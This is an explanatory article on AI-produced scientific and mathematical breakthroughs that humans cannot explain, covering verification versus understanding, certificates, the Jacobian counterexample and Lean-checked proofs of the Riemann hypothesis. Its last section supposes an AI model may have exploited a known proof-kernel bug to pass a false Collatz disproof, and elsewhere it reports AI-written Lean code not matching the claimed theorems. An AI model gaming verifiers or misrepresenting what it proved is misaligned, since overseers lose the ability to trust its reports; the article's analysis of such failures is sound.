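# Breakthroughs from superhuman AI that humans cannot explain, and how they could be assessed

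## What it means for a breakthrough to be unverifiable

An unexplained breakthrough is a result in science, medicine or mathematics that appears to be right although no human can say why. Such results are older than artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Carter points out that people have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years, and researchers still do not fully understand how it works. But metformin reached patients after years of human work, from herbal medicine and chemical purification to animal studies and clinical trials. A highly capable AI system could skip most of that work and reach a result by reasoning that the best people in the field cannot follow. Doctors, engineers or governments would then have to decide what to do with the result.

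In one imagined case, an AI system presents the structure of a molecule as a cure for a certain cancer. Chemists can make the molecule, but no oncologist can work out why it should cure the cancer, or why the system chose it over thousands of similar molecules. In another, an AI system produces equations that unify gravity with quantum theory, the physics of matter at the smallest scales. Physicists can, with effort, use them to calculate results, but nobody can see where the equations come from or what they mean.

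Neither case has happened, though parts of both have. In mathematics, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three AI-assisted results on a single day in November 2026. Two are proofs that solutions of two different sets of equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. The third is a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, and it consists of computer code with no written paper. In physics, AI programs have designed experiments that no human had thought of. A paper on quantum gravity written with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra drew wide attention in November 2026, but the physicist Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, judged that it comes nowhere near establishing a theory of quantum gravity. Medicine offers fewer examples.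 AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Drugs that companies discovered or designed with AI are in human trials, but none had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

### Four questions about one result

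"Unverifiable" is probably the wrong word for the molecule, whether or not it fits the equations. Oncologists could give the molecule to some patients, withhold it from others and compare how many survive. They could do this without an explanation of how it works, but it is easy to confuse being unable to explain a result with being unable to check it. There are four separate questions to distinguish.

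Is the claim true? The molecule either cures the cancer or it does not, whatever anyone believes.

People judge a breakthrough by the evidence for it, such as trial results for the molecule or agreement with measurements for the equations. They may have good evidence for a false claim for a while, or no evidence for a true one.

What mechanism makes a breakthrough work? A drug's mechanism is the chain of causes that produces its effect, and metformin has one even if nobody ever finds it. The question fits the equations of a fundamental law less well, because the law may have no deeper mechanism. The closest equivalent is to ask what the symbols stand for in nature.

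Whether a human can explain a breakthrough depends on who is asking, when they ask, and what standard an explanation must meet. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) takes its standard from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. By that standard, a physicist who can accurately calculate what happens near a black hole understands the equations only if they can also say roughly what happens before running any numbers.

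Understanding a breakthrough is different from understanding how the AI arrived at it. A biochemist might work out the molecule's mechanism by ordinary laboratory methods and never learn how the system came to propose it. A full account of what happened inside the system, in turn, might not explain how the molecule works. Carter therefore distinguishes the problem of understanding what AI systems produce from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to understand what goes on inside neural networks.

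Verification means establishing that a claim is true, or that a product does what its makers say, whether or not anyone knows why. Understanding means grasping why a result holds, well enough to explain it, extend it and say where it would fail. A result can be verified without being understood. For example, the physicist Krenn and two colleagues used AI algorithms to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes give off. Hundreds of researchers had worked on such detectors for twenty to thirty years. The algorithms found more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive. Anyone can confirm this by computing a design's performance, by hand or with software unrelated to the algorithm that found it. But after half a year of analysis, the team still could not say why the designs worked. The molecule would also be verified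 but not understood after a successful trial, as would the equations if they kept predicting measurements correctly.

The reverse also happens, when people can follow an explanation that nobody has verified. Suppose the AI system had also explained that the molecule starves the tumour by blocking a protein that feeds it. Every oncologist could follow this explanation, but it could still be false, because nobody had tried the molecule on a patient. If it were false, the oncologists would understand only the argument, since nobody can understand why a result holds if it does not hold. Mathematicians face the same problem. *After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), recalls a complaint that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn made in 1993 about William Thurston's celebrated theorem on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. Thurston's insight was major but his proofs were incomplete,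 and Jaffe and Quinn argued that this combination can block a field, because others can neither rely on the theorem nor get much credit for finishing it.

De Toffoli and Duede describe two notions of proof that correspond to this split. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check step by step. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to occur together because no human could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas that made the theorem true. An AI system may be able to. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a formally certified answer without an intelligible proof does not really solve a mathematical problem. That is persuasive for mathematics, where understanding is a large part of what people want. It applies poorly to the molecule, because a patient whose tumour had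 gone would consider the treatment a success even if nobody could explain how it worked.

### Not yet understood, too long to read, beyond human concepts

A process that people cannot follow is usually called "epistemically opaque", a term the philosopher Humphreys (2008) defines in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know at t some of the process's epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, such as those of a changing climate, whose calculations are so fast and so many that no person or group could reproduce them. He argued that humans were no longer the best judges available in a growing number of fields, and now faced the problem of how to evaluate methods that go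 beyond their own abilities, which he called the "anthropocentric predicament".

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that the definition leaves unclear what counts as an "epistemically relevant element". If we divide a simulation into a few large stages, a scientist may well know the outcome of each, and the simulation is then not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart thinks this is still too narrow, and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This version fits the molecule and the equations better because it allows for degrees and covers understanding as well as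 checking.

It still leaves several quite different conditions under one word.

A result may be *not yet understood*. Humphreys's definition allows for this by including "at time t". In 2017 an AI program of Krenn's found a new way to produce entangled photons, particles of light whose properties stay linked at a distance, and the physicists later worked out the principle. Krenn and Champion report that working out the principle usually takes weeks. Tao ordered the three November proofs by how far mathematicians had "digested" them, which also treats understanding as something that takes time and comes in stages.

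Another result may be *too long for anyone to read*, even if a student could follow each step. The standard example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. To prove it, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed a computer to check a property of more than 1,000 configurations. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called the proof unsurveyable because no mathematician could do that by hand in a reasonable time. A long proof may later be shortened. Alpöge (2026), who found the Riemann proof with Anthropic's model Claude, expects massive simplifications. Length also doesn't prevent a machine from checking a proof.

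The most troubling possibility is a result whose explanation is beyond human concepts, so that even a short and patient account would fail. Krenn and Champion argue that humans look for simplified models because their memory and speed are limited, and that a system with different resources could form scientific models no human can understand. But no physicist in 1850 had the concepts for quantum mechanics, and students now learn it in a year or two. The fact that a result doesn't fit our present concepts is therefore weak evidence that humans could never understand it. It is also hard to see how anyone could establish that a result was permanently out of reach. Six months of failure with the detectors is equally consistent with someone understanding them later.

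If the equations are not yet understood, physicists can keep studying them. If they are too long to follow, software can check the derivation, and someone may shorten it. If they lie beyond human concepts, people can only test their predictions.

### What people lose without an explanation

Some philosophers and scientists would reply that theories have only ever been tested from outside. On this view, called instrumentalism, a scientific theory is a tool for predicting observations, and its explanation is a memory aid. The physicist Deutsch attacked instrumentalism in *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of his 1990s book *The Fabric of Reality*. He imagines that a visitor from another planet leaves behind an oracle that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing, and he argues that science would hardly change. Given the design of a spaceship, the oracle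 could predict that the ship would explode on takeoff, but it could not have designed the ship or shown how to prevent the explosion. To fix the design, engineers would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work. The oracle would replace experiments, but people would still need theories. Deutsch adds that the physical world is, in a sense, already such an oracle, because any experiment people perform produces a result without an explanation.

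Part of Deutsch's argument does not apply to the cases considered here. His oracle only answers questions, whereas an AI system that produces a molecule has also designed it, and might produce a second one if tumours became resistant. Two of his other points still apply. One is that weather forecasts come with explanations because forecasts are imperfect. It matters to someone packing a bag whether tomorrow's wind comes from a nearby area of high pressure or a distant hurricane, since the precautions differ. An explanation helps the user judge how far to trust a prediction and what else to expect. A doctor with the unexplained molecule and a patient unlike anyone in the trial would not have that help.

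Researchers also use explanations to decide which theories to test, because there are infinitely many testable theories and they could never try them all. For example, the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold is testable, but nobody will ever test it because it comes with no account of how grass could do that. The molecule also lacks such an account, so oncologists would need another reason to spend years testing it and risk their patients' trust. That reason might be the system's track record, meaning how often its earlier proposals turned out right.

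Chiang (2000) imagined a society that had stopped asking for explanations it could follow. The one-page story, published in *Nature*, is written as an editorial from 25 years after the journal last received a report of original research. "Metahumans", people whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, now do all the science and share it through a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. Human scientists have turned to hermeneutics, the interpretation of texts. They decipher cryptic translations of metahuman papers and take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work. Some study a giant particle collider under the Gobi Desert from afar, using a portable neutrino detector that is itself a metahuman device they do not understand. A check that relies on a second opaque instrument only moves the problem to that instrument. Chiang's narrator accepts all this calmly. The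 benefits of metahuman science are plain, and nobody in the story worries that a result might be wrong. Krenn and Champion believe their own field is close to entering such a world.

### Why this belongs to catastrophic risk

In a 2026 essay, Carter gave the name "legibility problem" to the risk that scientific knowledge from AI systems becomes incompatible with human understanding. Carter compares this to chess, where the best programs play moves that grandmasters cannot fully explain but still study and trust, because the programs are unquestionably the stronger players. Carter expects AI to put science in a similar position, and argues that discoveries cannot be deployed if they cannot be interpreted. Carter sees the chief risk as discoveries being lost in a mass of output that no human institution can interpret or use.

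Carter's own examples count against that claim. Doctors used metformin, and chess players use engines' moves, so people seem quite willing to use what they cannot interpret if it shows some outward sign of success. The equations may well go unused, because their success might show only in measurements that no one can yet make. The molecule would visibly shrink tumours, so the more likely mistake would be using it too widely and too soon.

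Relying on a breakthrough that nobody can explain can lead to catastrophe, because a useful result may spread widely before its harms appear. A drug trial shows only that the drug worked in the patients who took it, for the months they were observed. Someone who understood the drug could also say where it would stop working or begin to do harm. Suppose health services gave the drug to a hundred million healthy people as a preventive, and it did slow damage that appeared only after ten years. All of them would carry the damage before the first case came to light, and nobody would know how to reverse it. Withdrawing a result also becomes harmful once people depend on it. Hospitals may have closed their older treatment programmes, or engineers may have built a power grid on the unexplained equations, and the people who could have managed without the result may have retired.

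A result can also pass a test of whether it works and be dangerous because it works. Krenn and Champion ask whether humans can safely validate discoveries that they do not genuinely understand. The potentially catastrophic outcomes they list include accidentally discovering an easily reproduced bioweapon and accidentally discovering an algorithm that breaks modern encryption.

The risk of accepting a false breakthrough depends heavily on the field. Mathematicians have software that checks every step of a proof, however long. Physics has nothing like it, as Oppenheim points out. Oppenheim expects more false alarms like the one in quantum gravity and warns that the next paper's flaws may be harder to spot.

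## When checking a result is easier than finding it

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. One way to factor 8051 by hand is to divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, but the 23rd, 83, goes into 8051 exactly 97 times. The search takes several minutes, but anyone given the answer can check it in seconds by multiplying 83 by 97.

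Someone who noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7² could skip the search for its factors, because that equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. A lucky guess could also produce them. Multiplying them confirms the answer equally well in every case, so the person checking does not need to know how it was found or trust whoever found it. This kind of check is very useful when the answer comes from an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow.

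Finding a number's prime factors becomes much harder than checking them as the number grows. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second, and the security of the internet depends on this difference. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (Wei) gives the everyday example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check.

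### Certificates and the class NP

The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets anyone confirm a result quickly, however hard it was to find. Computer scientists use certificates to define a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

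The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. There are far too many groups of 300 to try, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. But if someone names 300 users, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs to confirm that they are all friends. It is harder to confirm that no such group exists, because nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would reliably prove it.

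The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether P and NP are the same class, which would mean that a computer could quickly answer any question whose "yes" it can quickly check. The problem remained open in December 2026. Fortnow believes that the classes differ, but does not expect to live to see a proof by people or machines.

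Most experts share this belief, partly because many people have looked for fast methods and failed, but such failures are weak evidence. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a two-year-old draft that cites the same kind of failure as evidence that two other well-known problems had no substantially faster algorithms. Faster algorithms for both appeared in October 2026. In the same month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about the least time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP problem. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time for n variables as roughly 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n). That is less time than the hypothesis says is necessary, but still vastly more than checking a solution takes. A result in November went in the other direction. Aaronson (2026),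 in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had considered a warm-up for the real problem since the late 1970s.

A solution to P versus NP might change little in practice. Fortnow points out that P and NP could be equal through an algorithm too slow to use. They could also differ while existing software handles the cases people care about well.

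### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 a certificate settled a problem that had been open for 87 years. The problem concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If a second polynomial map can undo the first, the first map's determinant must be the same nonzero number everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the reverse is true. The Jacobian conjecture is that any polynomial map with a constant, nonzero determinant can be undone by another polynomial map.

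On 19 July Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, announced a map of three variables for which the conjecture fails:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who knows some algebra can check this counterexample. They first confirm that three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). With the first input, x and y are zero, so every term is zero except the z in f₁. With the second, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then f₁ is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, f₂ is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and f₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The third input reverses the signs of x and y, which leaves f₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of f₂ and f₃, both of which are zero. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send the same output back to three different inputs.

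They then confirm that the determinant is constant by working out how fast each of the three outputs changes with each of the three inputs, and combining the nine resulting expressions by a standard rule. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, which leaves −2. The cancellation holds for all values of x, y and z, so a limited amount of algebra covers infinitely many points.

A computer can do all of this almost instantly. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does it with a short piece of Mathematica code. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up the next morning to find that others had already verified the result. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it independently with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.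 When the blogger minimaxir (2026) gave the counterexample to several language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash confirmed all of it, while MiniMax M3 reached its length limit without answering.

Finding the map was much harder. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that it is easy to find polynomial maps with a constant determinant or maps that merge points, but hard to find one that does both.

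The check did not explain why such a map exists. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that people could see it was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits David Speyer with a geometric explanation soon afterwards, on 23 July. The map comes from a curve in the plane and the straight lines that touch it. Three of these tangent lines pass through a typical point of the plane, so a map that takes a tangent line and a position along it to a point in the plane can reach the same point in three ways. Further steps make the determinant constant without removing this overlap.

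van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, took a different route. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and found it "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at the example. By starting from the expression x + x²y + x³z and making the simplest choice at each stage, van den Essen reached essentially the same map with elementary algebra. This does not mean that the map had been easy to find. Van den Essen already knew that a counterexample existed, and took the starting expression from a feature of Alpöge's.

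The certificate also has a limited scope. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension, but the two-variable case is still open. If the conjecture had been true, mathematicians would have needed a proof covering infinitely many maps rather than a single formula.

### Five kinds of check

Most claims do not come with a certificate. They fall into five kinds, based on the best check available for each. The imagined cancer molecule and the equations for quantum gravity each involve claims of several kinds.

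| Best available check | Claim about the molecule | Claim about the equations |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate | "Chemists can make it": the recipe is the certificate | "They have a solution that describes a black hole": the solution is the certificate |
| A proof | None, since no proof can show what happens in a body | "They reduce to Einstein's equations at large scales" |
| Repeated trials | "It shrinks tumours" | "They predict the outcome of this laboratory experiment" |
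| A single prediction about the future | "It is harmless after 20 years" | "The next star to collapse in our galaxy will give off this signal" |
| No practical check | "No other molecule would have worked better" | "They describe what happens inside a black hole" |

The recipe is only loosely a certificate, because chemists have to follow it and measure what they get. A proof about the equations would show only what follows from them. The equations could reduce to Einstein's at large scales and still be wrong about nature at small scales.

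People who call the molecule a cure usually mean several of these claims at once. Doctors could test whether it shrinks tumours by scanning a few hundred patients before and after treatment, and they might know within months. Finding out whether it is harmless after 20 years would take 20 years. Treating more patients would make rare harms easier to detect, but would not shorten the wait. The claim that it is harmless also resembles the "no" answer about Facebook friends, because one clear case of delayed harm would refute it, but no number of healthy patients would prove that the next one will be safe.

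Some claims could be checked, but nobody does so. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines an AI system that detects cancer on a scan where no human can see it. Examiners who treat doctors' opinions as the right answers will mark this as a mistake. The patient might develop visible cancer a year later, but someone would have to go back to the system's answer to see that it was right. The problem is worse when a system recommends a treatment that doctors think is harmful. They would understandably refuse to give it, since it might injure the patient, so they would never learn whether it worked. Chess programs are easier to test because they can play each other without injuring anyone, and the result of a game doesn't depend on a grandmaster's opinion.

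### Is checking easier in general?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, has argued that checking is much easier than finding in almost every area of research and engineering. It is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to test a quantum computer than to build one. Physicists can see that general relativity explains what they observe, though few could have invented it. If this holds for the work of AI systems, people could delegate research they cannot do themselves and still judge the results.

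Checking a result is also easier when someone points out where to look. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike says that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a large program but can much more easily judge whether a particular suspected bug is real. A specific criticism can therefore work like a certificate that something is wrong. For example, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years, until Percy Heawood pointed out a flaw that others could then see. But a result may still have a flaw that nobody has pointed out.

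John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly wrong about how easy it is to check results (*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, 2024). He says that if he picked one of his household possessions at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was worse than it needed to be, in ways that mattered to him but that he had not noticed. For instance, a desk and screen might hold his neck at a bad angle for years before he connected them with the pain. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers do not notice. Wentworth expects the same to happen when people hand over research to AI systems, because they will not know what to look for.

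In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth gives cases that are harder to check. Someone who wants the fridge that best serves their long-term values cannot write down a test for it. If a hundred workers each make one part of a product and the product fails, a worker may never learn whether their own part was sound. A reader usually can't tell from a biology paper alone whether its main result is correct.

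One reply to Wentworth is that Christiano claimed only that checking is easier than finding, not that it is easy. A buyer who overlooks a fridge's defects would have even more trouble building a better fridge. Other commenters add that people can tell whether a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. They also argue that choosing a fridge is not a problem in the sense of complexity theory, because nobody has specified what counts as a right answer. This last point also limits the case for Christiano's claim, because P versus NP compares finding and checking only for problems whose answers are quick to check. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that checking is easier in general.

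Christiano's examples mostly allow repeated trials. Engineers can run a quantum computer as often as they like, and physicists can compare a theory with many measurements. Wentworth's examples are mixed. Other laboratories could settle the biology result by repeating the experiment, even though a reader of the paper can't. The failed product has a hundred parts but only one outcome to judge them by, and there is no practical way to check which fridge is best. The two sides are therefore often discussing different claims, even when the object is the same. Wei argues that a website like Instagram is easy to check because people can quickly see whether it works. Wentworth's example is a contractor's code that may have security holes, and a visitor learns almost nothing about those from seeing that the site works.

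Checking a result can also be harder than finding it. It is easy to write a computer program that obviously stops, but there is no general method for telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A customer with plenty of alternatives can sensibly refuse any program that comes without a clear reason to believe it stops, and ask for another. But the molecule may be the only cure available, and people could die if it is refused.

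Christiano is probably right that checking a result is easier than finding it in most fields, but a doctor cannot decide from that whether to use the molecule. Even chemists who had designed it themselves would have to wait 20 years to learn about its long-term effects. Checking helps the doctor only if it can be finished before the decision has to be made. Wentworth argues that a single property can block the whole plan if people's safety depends on it and they cannot verify it. Whether that applies here depends on how the molecule will be used. A patient with months to live mainly needs to know that it shrinks tumours and does not kill sooner than the cancer would. A health service that wants to give it to healthy people as a preventive also needs to know what it does after 20 years.

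## Machine-checked proofs that no one can read

A single formula refuted the Jacobian conjecture, but proving a theorem about infinitely many cases usually takes a longer argument, and some proofs are too long for anyone to check by hand. People or AI systems can instead write the proof in a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

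### A proof in three lines

Lean needs a formal statement of the theorem, in a language that leaves no room for interpretation, and a proof term, which spells out how to build the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that the term proves the statement. Here is a complete example:

```
theorem swap (rain cold : Prop) :
    rain ∧ cold → cold ∧ rain :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

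The first two lines are the statement. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". For any two claims, here named "rain" and "cold", if "rain and cold" is true then "cold and rain" is true.

The last line is the proof term. Lean treats a proof as an object that people can take apart and reassemble. Suppose h is a proof of "rain and cold". It must contain a proof of "rain" on the left and a proof of "cold" on the right. The term takes out both parts and swaps them, which gives a proof of "cold and rain".

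To check this, the kernel works out what each part proves and compares the result with the statement. If the author had forgotten to swap the parts, the term would contain a proof of "rain" where the statement requires a proof of "cold", and the kernel would reject the term. The kernel applies a fixed set of rules to symbols, regardless of what they mean, and the rules are the same whether a proof has three lines or millions.

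People rarely write long proof terms by hand. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* has an example in which a command called "grind" finds the whole proof by itself. Such commands, and the AI systems that use them, can make mistakes while searching for a proof without affecting the check, because the kernel checks only the final term. Similarly, anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, without knowing how someone found them.

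Proofs in Lean can also use anything in Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Until recently, it took people years to put a major proof into a form a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. Its formal proof took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines in earlier proof assistants. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI agents had written in 11 days.

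### The Riemann proof

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann stated a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single line in the complex plane. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

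On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing a proof found with Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than humans have ever written. The code proves five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function.

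No paper accompanied the code. Alpöge wrote in a note that a paper would have run to over 250,000 pages and that posting it would be inappropriate. Three days later he said the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the actual length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge also admitted that he had let the proof grow, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

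That guess was right. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. It passed every check a day later (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Most of the original's length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude had written it, not from the theorem. Mathematicians have begun to write guides to the argument, but the theorem was verified before anyone could read a full account of why it is true.

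Mathematicians had started to publish in this order a few months earlier. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes Lean as a kind of time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before they write it up in a form others can follow. Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the equations of fluid flow, held back a result in September because the Lean check had not finished.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. It is a draft of about 900 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. Mathematicians had confirmed the 17 million lines of the machine-checked proof in about a day, but Williams reported on 24 November that they were still working through Masullo's draft.

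### What mathematicians checked

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four criteria for judging claims of this kind in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-written papers in October, many of them with Lean code, and Buzzard wanted to explain how much the code proved. Three papers without Lean code had already been retracted because of a sign error. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its library, applied Buzzard's criteria to Alpöge's proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it met all four.

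Someone first has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and Buzzard shows how easy it is to get the statement wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and that Lean accepts as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so people would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because an AI system could then prove the wrong theorem and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

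The Riemann hypothesis was a good case because its definition was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The definition takes one line: for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. A number theorist can read the definition in a minute, although no one can read the other 17 million lines.

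The code must also compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he refused to comment on the proof until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all of Alpöge's files compiled on the day of the release. Dozens of other people also compiled them and produced the same exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes.

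A third check confirms that the code proves the statement the experts vetted. This is necessary because Lean lets authors define new notation, so a line that appears to state the Riemann hypothesis may mean something else. Authors can also add axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, or leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry". Lean's reference manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a tool called comparator for both. Someone trustworthy writes a separate file containing only the statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof. Comparator then tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement, including every definition it depends on, and uses only permitted axioms. Alpöge's proof passed this comparison with two independent tools, and Sutherland found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

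Finally, several kernels had to accept the proof, in case one had a bug. They checked the exported file, which cannot run any hidden code. Nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, took 28 minutes on Sutherland's machine. Another, con-leche, accepted nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. None of the kernels found a false step, but Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche because the one that came with Lean could not process one of the definitions. A third kernel stopped at its time limit on five files until he raised the limit.

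### Where the check can fail

According to Lean's manual, people still have to assume after all these checks that Lean's logic is sound, the comparison tool works, no bug affects every kernel at once, and nobody made a mistake in stating the theorem.

Mistakes in the statement are probably the most common of these in practice. Of the 290 or so OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. For example, one paper claims to settle an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary. Other statements are too long to check easily. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions missing from Mathlib.

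A correct Lean proof also does not show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with the accompanying Lean proof and found that the two do not correspond. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean may repair or replace it, and Lean checks only the result. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. That result covers all possible texts, so it does not prevent people from checking a particular paper. The mismatch does not cast doubt on a theorem whose Lean statement is correct, but it means that a readable account of the Riemann proof will need to be checked separately, even if the code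 is certain to be correct.

Kernels can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, will always eventually produce 1. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the official kernel had skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition, which allowed a proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same method could have been used to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis. Nanoda did make that check, but Kumar had used a week-old version that lacked the fix for an unrelated bug. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the disproof got past both kernels, but cannot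 rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

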